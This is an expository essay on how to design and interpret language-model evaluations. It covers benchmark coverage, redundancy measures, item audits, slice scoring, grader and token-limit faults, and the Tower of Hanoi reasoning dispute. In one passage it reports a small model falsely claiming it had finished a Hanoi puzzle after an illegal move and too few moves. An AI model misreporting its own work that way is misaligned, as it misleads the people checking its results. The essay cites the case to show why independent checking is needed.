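Questions that a model fails are more likely to be faulty than questions in the full pool. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and a model answers 95% of the other 980 correctly. It misses 49 of those, and the grader marks it wrong on nearly all of the 20 faulty ones. Faulty questions are then 2% of the pool but about 29% of the collected failures. Rerunning the model won't remove them, and variants of a question may have the same fault if it lies in an ambiguous instruction. Testing people will usually expose faulty questions, because people who understand the question will also be marked wrong.

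A human baseline also shows whether the questions are easy for people. Santelmo and colleagues intended their questions to be easy, but they had no human scores and list this as a limitation.

Evaluators can test fewer people when the gap between human and model scores is large. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tests tasks such as counting separate regions in an image, three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 9 of the 85 questions right, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got three. The three people scored between 94.1% and 97.6%, so testing more people would hardly change the conclusion.

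Human and model scores are much closer on *Humanity's First Exam*. A seed was kept only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly. Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while the five best models did better, at 96% to 98%. If the human average comes from the same answers used to select the seeds, new raters would probably score slightly lower, because the selection removed questions that the original raters happened to get wrong.

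These numbers are evidence against the idea that the exam measures a wide gap between people and the best models. The exam does show that even the best models sometimes fail questions they can usually answer. To compare people's consistency fairly, each person would need to answer whole families of questions several times, and people also make slips when they are tired or bored. Average scores also can't show whether the raters and the models find the same questions hard, since their errors could fall on different ones.

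### Whether such failures matter

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure what a model can do at its best and hide how badly it can fail. They say that automated work and critical tasks require high confidence that a model will succeed every time. Rojas makes the related point that small error rates add up when a model must complete many steps. Both arguments depend on how closely a real job's steps resemble the exam's questions, and on whether anything catches mistakes along the way.

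A sceptic can object that the questions are curiosities. In *BrainBench* (2026), Tang tested eight models on 100 brainteasers, including whether to walk or drive a rental car to the return lot, which few people need help with. Even Rojas, who thinks the DeepMind exam useful, concedes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026) that easy questions are "a narrow slice" of what people ask chatbots and that a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles messy research or long coding tasks. The Shock Value criterion strengthens this objection because it favours embarrassing failures over those with serious consequences.

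In the EPFL results, models that scored well on a general index of ten text benchmarks also tended to do well on the students' text questions. Santelmo and colleagues take this as evidence that their questions measure general reasoning and are not just a collection of tricks. But if the two scores always agreed, the new questions would add little information beyond the index.

The best closed models were about 10 points more accurate than the best open-weight ones, and open-weight models tended to do worse than closed models with similar index scores. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned the open-weight models to well-known benchmarks. The students' choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap. If they were looking for questions that closed models would get wrong, as seems likely, their choices would have lowered those models' scores and made the gap look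 smaller.

A failure's importance therefore depends on the ability behind it. Miscounting mugs is trivial in itself, but a model that counts warehouse stock from photographs needs the same ability. An evaluator could check whether the models that do worst on the counting questions also make the most mistakes with real stock photographs. If they don't, the counting questions are a poor guide to that job, however surprising the errors look.

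## Choosing what a suite covers and how to score it

Whether a failure matters depends on what the model will be used for, so an evaluator should start by writing down the claim the suite has to support. Suppose a phone company wants to claim that a model can answer customers' questions about their bills. The evaluator lists the abilities this takes and marks which available tests require each one.

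| Ability | Exam questions | Arithmetic word problems | Finding facts in long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one charge in a 40-page bill | no | no | yes |
| Adding and comparing charges | no | yes | no |
| Putting payments in date order | no | no | no |
| Answering questions such as "Which calls weren't free?" | no | no | no |
| Saying so when the bill doesn't contain the answer | no | no | no |

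Coverage is the share of relevant task types that a suite samples, here two out of five, or 40%. The exam questions would not increase coverage even if they made up most of the items. Because coverage depends on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities, the empty rows are more useful than the percentage.

Most of the rows will come from customers' real questions. Others, such as extremely long bills for a model with a fixed-size state, may come from the architecture. Some questions need two abilities at once, and Minsky and Papert showed that two easy tasks can combine into a hard one. Five abilities make ten pairs, so the evaluator will usually have to pick the pairs that customers need most.

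### What a benchmark really requires

A benchmark's name is weak evidence for a "yes" in such a table. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tested whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest by damaging a model and seeing which scores fell. They defined ten abilities, such as deduction and ordering events, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then estimated which of the tested model's weights mattered most for each set of questions, and set about the top 1% of the weights in certain layers to zero.

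If the intact model scores *P* on a benchmark, the damaged model scores *P*<sub>*a*</sub>, and guessing would score *P*<sub>0</sub>, the impact of ability *a* is

(*P* − *P*<sub>*a*</sub>) / (*P* − *P*<sub>0</sub>)

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 75% to 50%, the impact is 0.5, because the model has lost half of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the study's main model, each of the ten benchmarks depended on several abilities. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on the weights for time order and everyday cause and effect, and only moderately on those for deduction. GSM8K's word problems depended more on the weights for stored knowledge and relations between things than on those for quantitative reasoning.

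These profiles describe how one small model gets its answers, which may differ from what the questions require. If Llama answers LogiQA without much deduction, the questions may not need deduction, or Llama may be using a shortcut. Zeroing weights can also damage abilities other than the intended one. The results are a good reason to doubt a label, but an evaluator would do better to fill in the table by writing matched items that differ only in whether they need the ability.

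### Many scores, few separate measurements

Evaluators have plenty of benchmarks to choose from. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Chao Wang (2026) counted 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduced or updated a test for language models, including 5,277 in 2025. But a new benchmark adds little to a suite if its scores rise and fall with those of the benchmarks already in it.

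Here are four imaginary models and three benchmarks:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| Q | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| R | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| S | 90 | 80 | 75 |

Anyone who knows a model's algebra score can work out its geometry score by subtracting 10, so the correlation between the two is 1. Reading has a correlation of 0 with both. Effective dimensionality summarises this in one number. For *k* benchmarks, write the correlation of every benchmark with every other, and with itself, in a *k* by *k* table. Then

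effective dimensionality = *k*² / (sum of the squares of all the entries)

The value is *k* if all the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. In the example, five of the nine entries are 1 and the rest are 0, so the value is 9/5, or 1.8.

Adding a trigonometry test that also tracks algebra would lower the value to 16/10, or 1.6, even though the suite would still cover everything it did before. The value falls because it reflects how far one pattern dominates the scores. Adding a fourth benchmark uncorrelated with the others would instead raise it to 16/6, or about 2.7.

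*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied a close variant of this formula to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks, and found an effective dimensionality of 1.7. Two of the six, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge), had a correlation of 0.96, so the average nearly counted one measurement twice. The model with the best average ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

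The number of categories in a benchmark was a poor guide to its breadth. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software tools, has 20 categories but an effective dimensionality of only 1.5. BigCodeBench, a set of practical coding tasks, had an effective dimensionality of 29. Chance variation inflates these figures, and only eight or nine of BigCodeBench's dimensions stood out from what random data would produce. Sha and Zhao therefore recommend using the measure to spot redundancy and warn against reading it as a count of abilities.

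The result also depends on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models, scores on the mathematics benchmark and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of about +0.5 because larger models did better on both. Within a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. An evaluator who looked only at the full list might have dropped one benchmark as partly redundant and missed a real difference between models of similar strength.

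The measure has a more basic weakness as a way to find blind spots. If every model in the table fails a task completely, the scores don't vary, so the task contributes nothing. If every model is a transformer, scores on a copying test might track general ability, but adding recurrent models could break that correlation. The evaluator therefore needs several model families in the table before dropping a test as redundant.

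### Benchmarks as slices of a solid

Stereology is the mathematics of working out a solid's shape from its slices or projections. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Jason Wang, 2026) applies it to benchmarks by treating a model's abilities as a solid body and each benchmark as a measurement of the body's width in one direction. Two bodies can have the same width in every measured direction and still differ in the directions between.

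The main theorem limits how much they can differ. Apart from measurement error and a constant, the limit is *R* × *m*<sup>−1/(*d*−1)</sup>, where *m* is the number of benchmarks, *d* is their effective dimensionality and *R* is the greatest distance of any model from the average. Halving the limit therefore takes 2<sup>*d*−1</sup> times as many benchmarks, or four times as many when *d* is 3 and 16 times as many when *d* is 5. Adding items to the same benchmarks doesn't lower this limit, because it only measures the same widths more precisely.

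Jason Wang found an effective dimensionality between 2.86 and 4.80 among the better half of the models on three leaderboards with 6 to 12 benchmarks each. A more varied collection of 31 benchmarks reached about 7. Variety therefore helps, but the effective dimensionality is still far below the number of benchmarks.

The paper's claim that top rankings are "structurally indeterminate" has weaker support. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, the theorem allows two models with the same scores to differ by up to 21.2 units, compared with a gap of 0.17 between the top two. But the ball's radius *R* is only 5.05, so no two models in it can be more than about 10.1 units apart. The limit therefore excludes no pair of models, and we can learn little about any real pair by comparing it with 0.17.

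A simpler and more convincing experiment in the paper randomly split 12 benchmarks into two halves, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the two halves had different top models. This suggests that which model came out best depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

The paper also gives a method for picking a small suite, and reports that seven of the 12 benchmarks were enough for 90% coverage. A smaller suite saves computing time, but because the method works from the scores on those 12 benchmarks, it can't reveal an ability that all of them leave out. Finding such an omission requires a list that starts from the claim.

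### Testing the test before running a model

After choosing an ability, the evaluator needs items that distinguish the intended rule from its rivals, and can check on paper whether they do. For example, items in the inference task from HANS could all use the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." Two rivals to the intended rule are the word-overlap rule and a rule that answers no to any passive premise, as BERT seemed to do after one-sided retraining.

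| Premise | Correct answer | Word-overlap rule | "Passive means no" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The actor paid the judge today. | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. The actor was paid by the judge. | no | yes | no |
| 3. The judge was paid by the actor. | yes | yes | no |

A thousand items like the first would not separate any of the rules. Adding the second item exposes the word-overlap rule but not the other rival rule. The second and third items are enough to separate all three rules without the first.

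Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this an identifiability audit in *Beyond Local Accuracy*. The evaluator lists the possible ways of answering, called policies, and says which have the property of interest. The items identify the property if no policy with it gives the same answers on every item as a policy without it. If two such policies did give the same answers, any score computed from those answers would be the same for both, and so wrong about one of them.

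Luo and colleagues applied the audit to logic puzzles whose answer is true, false or unknown. They compared an ideal policy with six faulty ones, including one that never changes its answer when the puzzle changes and one that reacts to any edit. They could vary the puzzle, the letters that stood for the three answers, and whether they used the answer the model wrote or the option it gave the highest probability. The table shows how many faulty policies still looked ideal as the researchers added conditions.

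| What the test includes | Faulty policies that look ideal |
|---|---|
| Original puzzles only | 6 |
| Also edits that change the answer | 3 |
| Also edits that don't change the answer | 2 |
| Also both ways of reading the answer | 1 |
| Also all six ways of assigning the letters | 0 |

The full design has 36 combinations of conditions, but a search found that two well-chosen ones were enough. One has to contain an edit that changes the answer, and the other an edit that doesn't. The audit can therefore make a test smaller as well as sounder, without using a model.

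Luo and colleagues then tested two small language models. The models answered 62.0% of the original puzzles correctly, but they got the original right, followed the edit that changed the answer and ignored the edit that didn't in only 32.4% of cases. Much of that gap comes from the stricter scoring. If errors were independent, a model that gets 62% of single puzzles right would get two in a row right only 38% of the time.

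In an earlier trial, when the models had answered the original version correctly, they kept their answer after 91.8% of the harmless edits but gave the correct new answer after only 16.8% of the edits that changed it. But the correct new answer was always "unknown", so a reluctance to say "unknown" could explain part of the failure.

The audit depends on how complete the list of faulty policies is. The two conditions are enough to catch the six on the list, but a seventh that nobody thought of might pass. Keeping some redundant conditions is an easy way to protect against this.

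A benchmark can also require something that no model could work out. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) audited DiscoverPhysics, in which models run experiments to discover the laws of simulated worlds. In two of the public worlds, the grading depended on a distinction that no available experiment could settle, so low marks for that distinction don't show that a model lacks an ability.

### Using the results for each item

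Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public collection of models' results on individual benchmark items. They recommend two statistics that exam boards have long used, difficulty and discrimination. An item's difficulty depends on the share of models that get it right. Its discrimination is how strongly success on the item correlates with success on the rest of the test.

An item that strong models miss and weak ones get right may have a wrong answer key, or it may expose the kind of failure the evaluator is looking for. If the strongest models lack an ability that some weaker ones have, the items that require it will show this pattern, called negative discrimination. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* treats testing an unintended skill as a fault in an item, which makes sense for a test of a single ability. In a suite meant to find blind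 spots, automatically deleting flagged items could remove the only ones that reveal a blind spot, so someone has to read each one first.

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in six benchmarks. They ranked six models by overall performance, collected 20 answers from each model to each item, and flagged an item if weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. Their threshold allows up to a 5% chance of flagging a sound item. They flagged 4% to 8% of items in MATH, not much more than chance could produce, but 48% to 58% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

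For GSM8K, the share ranged from 4% to 28%, depending on which six models were used. Whether an item is flagged can therefore depend as much on the choice of models as on the item.

### Scoring slices

A model can score 96% overall and still fail every item of one kind, so the evaluator should report the score and size of each slice. If the claim requires every ability in the table, the lowest slice score, called the worst-slice score, is the most relevant.

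Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose adding a number called Harmony, which runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to show how even a model's performance is across a benchmark. They sort the items into groups that the model treats similarly. A group with share *w* of the items and accuracy *a* gets a weight of

*w* × exp(−((*a* − *μ*)/*b*)²)

where *μ* is the overall accuracy and *b* depends on how spread out the groups' accuracies are. Harmony is high when these weights are evenly spread over the groups.

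Uzunoğlu and colleagues examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found some with very uneven groups of questions. Biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a school science test, so a model that is good at biology can look good at science in general. Removing near-duplicate items changed the models' accuracies significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony but hardly at all on those with high Harmony.

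But Harmony can fail to detect the uneven performance it is meant to measure. Suppose a benchmark has two groups of equal size and a model gets 90% on one and 50% on the other. Both scores are 20 points from the average of 70%, so the groups' weights are equal and Harmony is a perfect 1. The two group scores show the gap directly, and readers can understand them without a formula.

### What a clean slice can show

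Slices are small, so a perfect score on one is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails a fraction *f* of a certain kind of item, the chance that it gets *n* independent items of that kind all right is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 30 items and a failure rate of 9.5%, that chance is 5%. A perfect score on 30 items is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

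If a model makes no errors on *n* items, its highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 items without an error, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures assume that the items are independent. If the model treats thirty sentences from one template alike, they may count as little more than one item.

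Well-chosen items can provide far more evidence per item than a large random sample. Suppose models that lack an ability fail 90% of the items in a diagnostic test, while models that have it fail 10%. A correct answer is then nine times as likely from a model that has the ability as from one that lacks it. In work on harmful outputs, Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 4,400 random items to get equally strong evidence about whether a model fails 0.1% or 0.05% of the time. This is a strong argument for diagnostic items, provided the evaluator has checked the 90% and 10% failure rates on models whose abilities are already known.

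### False alarms among many slices

Suppose a suite has 20 slices of 30 items each and a model's true accuracy is 90% on every slice. The worst slice will score 80% or lower in about 78% of runs. The worst-slice score therefore tends to fall as the evaluator adds slices, even if the model has no particular weakness.

The evaluator needs a rule for which low scores to report. The next table compares three rules for this suite. The last column shows the chance of catching a slice where the model's true accuracy is only 70%.

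| Report a slice if the model makes | Chance of a false alarm somewhere in 20 sound slices | Chance of catching the weak slice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more errors in 30 items | 41% | 84% |
| 9 or more errors in 30 items | 4% | 57% |
| 7 or more errors in 30 items, and again in 30 new ones | 1% | 71% |

Requiring more errors before flagging a slice removes most of the false alarms but also misses many real weaknesses. Retesting the flagged slices removes more false alarms and misses fewer real weaknesses. It also adds little work, because only the flagged slices need new items, usually one or two out of 20. The items need to be new because reusing the old ones would partly repeat the same luck.

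The evaluator should also define the slices before seeing the results. Someone who sorts the errors afterwards can nearly always find a group of items that looks like a weakness.

### Repeated tries

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If it succeeds on 97% of tries and the tries are independent, it will get eight in a row right only about 78% of the time (0.97<sup>8</sup>).

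Independence is a strong assumption, and the average can't show whether it holds. A model that averages 97% might have a 3% chance of failing each item, or it might always fail the same 3% of items.

| Score | Occasional slips on every item | Always fails the same 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Single try | 97% | 97% |
| Right on all eight tries | 78% | 97% |
| Right at least once in eight tries | nearly 100% | 97% |

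A missing ability would produce the second pattern, so the evaluator should check for it by running each item several times. *Humanity's First Exam* combines repeated attempts with variants of each question for a similar reason.

The best score to report depends on how people will use the model. If a program can check the answers, as with code that has reliable tests, one success in eight attempts may be enough. If nobody checks them, the share of items that the model gets right on every attempt is more relevant.

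Repeated tries also make a ranking more stable. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, recommends them when small differences matter, because the largest swings between runs were about as big as the gaps between neighbouring models. However, repeating 30 items eight times doesn't add any new items to the test.

### A tie on an index and a gap at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also publishes versions for single fields, which can reverse the ranking of two models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that used the overall score to choose between them for writing code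 would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they expect of human colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

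The two companies' next models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on the index. But Hong (2026) found a large gap when comparing them on Epoch's tasks in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools, which many benchmark items don't. The work covers rows of the coverage table that the index samples little or not at all.

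The 17-point gap is uncertain. If the November test had about 11 tasks, like October's, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, so the gap could be smaller, or reversed, in a law firm or a hospital. An employer elsewhere would learn more from grading both models on a few dozen of its own tasks than from either of Epoch's numbers.

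## Finding out why a model fails

When a model fails on a slice of a test and again on new items from that slice, chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause could be a measurement fault, a shortcut the model learned, a gap in its training or a structural limit. An evaluator can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the failure goes away. It makes sense to start with the quickest changes, since an hour spent checking the answer key can save weeks of retraining.

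| Check | What it suggests if the failure disappears |
|---|---|
| Have people answer the items, and read what the grader marked wrong | The answer key or the grader was at fault |
| Raise the limit on output length | The model had run out of room |
| Ask for the same answer in another format | The format caused the failure, or the new format needs less work |
| Allow written reasoning, then tools | The model can do the task with more steps or outside help |
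| Train on some items and test on others built differently | The model had a gap in training or relied on a shortcut |
| Enlarge the model | The smaller model lacked capacity of some kind |
| Change the architecture but keep the training data | The old architecture was an obstacle |

Retraining needs the most careful follow-up. It can teach the model a new shortcut, as it did with BERT on HANS, so the evaluator also has to retest the cases the model used to get right.

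A failure caused by a structural limit should persist however long the model is trained, because the limit applies to every possible setting of the weights. Other failures can persist too, such as transformers' trouble with parity, so persistence alone doesn't prove a structural limit. It is better evidence if the point at which the model starts to fail shifts when the limiting resource changes, but shifts little when anything else does.

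Suppose a model can reverse lists of up to 40 words. The evaluator trains it on lists of up to 200 words, then repeats the training with twice the memory. The longest list it can handle would change differently under three explanations:

| | Gap in training | Memory limit | Solution that training seldom finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| After training on longer lists | 200 | 40 | about 40 |
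| After the same training with twice the memory | 200 | 80 | about 40 |

Using a bigger model is a poor substitute for the last row. A bigger model usually has more layers as well as more memory, and its developer may have trained it on more data, so an improvement could have several causes.

### Faulty keys and graders

Measurement faults can make a capable model look useless. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models, and found 15 recurring kinds of fault. One benchmark, RedSage-Bench, stopped each response at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the benchmark cut it off before it gave an answer, and the grader received nothing. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before grading raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

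Changing the program that extracts answers from the models' responses changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3. An extraction fault can therefore make one model's score badly wrong while barely affecting the others. If one model scores far below others of similar general ability, the evaluator should read its raw responses before investigating whether it lacks an ability.

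Berriche and colleagues also looked for wrong answer keys by flagging questions where most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with search engine access examined 998 of them, confirming 238 errors in the key and classifying 653 as false alarms. Agreement among models therefore helps find suspicious questions, but changing the key to match the majority would usually have made it worse.

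Even on a simple arithmetic benchmark, a model's score depends on how the grader extracts the answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) saved one set of Qwen3-8B's responses to GSM8K and graded it with three extraction rules. Scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% because of the extraction rule alone.

### Answers cut off too soon

Verma also ran the same model on GSM8K with different limits on output length:

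| Limit in tokens | Responses cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a limit of 256 tokens per response, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model can solve only about half of the problems. A benchmark should report the share of responses cut off beside the score so that evaluators can catch this mistake. Verma recommends raising the limit until almost no responses hit it and the score stops improving.

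The right token limit depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning. With written reasoning on and the limit still at 256 tokens, every response ran out of space before giving an answer, and the score was only 8.4%. Comparing scores with and without reasoning at that limit would have wrongly suggested that reasoning makes the model worse.

Raising the limit is harder when the correct answer is very long. This problem was central to the best-known recent dispute about why models fail.

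### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. It used puzzles because a model may have seen the questions in mathematics benchmarks during training.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

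A simulator checked each move, which matters because models can report success after an illegal move. In one example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small Qwen model broke the rules of a seven-disk Hanoi puzzle at move 23. It later reported that all the disks were in place after move 63, although the puzzle needs 127 moves. A grader that relied on the final statement would have marked the answer correct.

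Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero beyond a size that differed between models and puzzles. On Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left.

In Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, the models failed at about the same puzzle size whether or not the prompt included an algorithm for the solution. This suggests that they struggled mainly to carry out a long procedure, not to discover one. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

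### Objections and replies

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of his objections invalidated part of the results. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. They removed these cases from a revised version but kept their main claim, because most of the models they tested had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

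Lawsen also argued that models failed on Hanoi because the answers were too long. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, a 15-disk solution takes about 328,000 tokens, far over the limit. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550, and Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggested that models stop early to keep their answers short, and quoted one response that did so. Stopping early can explain missing moves but not illegal ones, and on eight disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. The revised Apple paper also drops puzzles with more than 12 disks, where length could have been a problem.

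When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution instead of the moves themselves, several models succeeded with 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a precise estimate. The result shows that the models knew the algorithm, but the new format tested a different ability, because writing a short program does not require keeping track of 32,767 moves. The Hanoi program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorised it.

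*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two leading models also collapsed on a circuit-based task as the number of steps grew. All of the difficult requests had completed, so failed requests did not cause the collapse. Letting the models run code greatly reduced it. Shojaee and colleagues object that tools would hide the reasoning they wanted to study. That is fair for a study of unaided reasoning, but someone who will use the model with a code tool needs to know how the two perform together.

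### Small errors in long solutions

A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden change in the model. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of making a mistake on any move, and one mistake ruins the solution:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The model is equally reliable on each move, but its score falls from 86% to almost nothing as the puzzle gains five disks, because small random errors build up over the extra moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation by asking for only the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle and varying *c*. The disks have shuffled labels, so a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy collapsed as *c* grew, in a pattern consistent with the explanation.

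But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results. If a model made a mistake about once every 40 moves, as the eight-disk failures suggest, it would solve five-disk puzzles only about 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12. The error rate per move therefore seems to rise with the number of disks, and the experiment that held the number at ten could not have detected this.

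Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random errors by setting DeepSeek-R1 to pick the most probable token every time. It still collapsed on Hanoi, at eight disks instead of nine. However, a model can make mistakes even when its token choices aren't random. In the blocks puzzle, the same change lowered the breaking point from 30 blocks to four. Both runs used the same weights and number of layers, so the difference is evidence against a structural limit at four blocks.

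### Later repetitions

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length objection more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often repeating loops of legal moves.

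The researchers concluded that output limits were only part of the problem. Their experiment is evidence against output length as the cause of failure at eight disks, but accumulated errors could still explain it, because the model had to get every batch of moves right. *LEAD* (2026) uses a more precise test. It gives the model the solution method and the current position, then asks for one move and the resulting position. An evaluator can then tell whether the model picked the wrong move or picked the right one and recorded its effect wrongly.

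The River Crossing results changed much more. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These cases are easier than their size suggests, because a simple routine works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the steps repeat until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken. With 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings.

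The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has few solutions, so puzzle size alone was a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini also had little trouble when the boat held two, as in the three-pair puzzle that defeated most of the models Apple tested. The three-pair failure was therefore specific to certain models, not a limit on reasoning models in general.

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended the tests to nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, and again found sharp drops beyond certain puzzle sizes, often of more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. They treat an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching because they expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. The Hanoi table above shows why that inference is weak, and Utsho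 and colleagues themselves use the same formula for accumulated errors.

Their checkers puzzle also shows why evaluators need to test the grader. The rules let a checker jump only over a checker of the other colour, but the grader's pseudocode requires only that the square in between be occupied. This error probably did little harm, because two legal slides would produce the same position as an illegal jump over a checker of the same colour.

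On balance, the dispute gives evidence that models are weak at carrying out long procedures, but not that they have a structural limit. No known theorem predicts failure at eight disks. A player can solve Hanoi by alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. If the model writes down the position after each move, its fixed number of layers doesn't stop it from continuing. Apple and these critics all tested finished models, so they didn't run the checks that would help most, which are training on small puzzles and varying one resource at a time.

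### When a newer model passes

A later success can settle some of these questions without any retraining. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 37.6% for the best verified commercial model as of that December and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

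The 3% score was not good evidence of a structural limit, since any of the four causes can produce a low score. One transformer that solved such puzzles would refute the claim that no transformer could, but it would still be true that o3 could not solve them with the resources it had in 2025. Outsiders can't say exactly what changed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the previous version of Astra impressive but complains that little is known about how it works.

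If a model passes a test that a theorem seemed to rule out, the theorem still holds. The model either belongs to a family the theorem doesn't cover, has more of the limiting resource, or passed without doing the task in the proof. Each explanation calls for a different next test. A pass is also weak evidence that the model can handle larger inputs. ARC puzzles come in a narrow range of sizes, so a model could solve them all and still fail on larger ones.

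The gains discredit forecasts that treated a low score as permanent. Minsky and Papert's 1988 forecast failed in the same way. An evaluator who finds a failure but can't prove it is inherent to the model family should therefore report the date and the model tested, and not claim that the whole family will never succeed.

### What the model was allowed to remember

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with unfamiliar games. A model has to explore each game to discover its rules and goal. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that leading models scored under 1% at launch.

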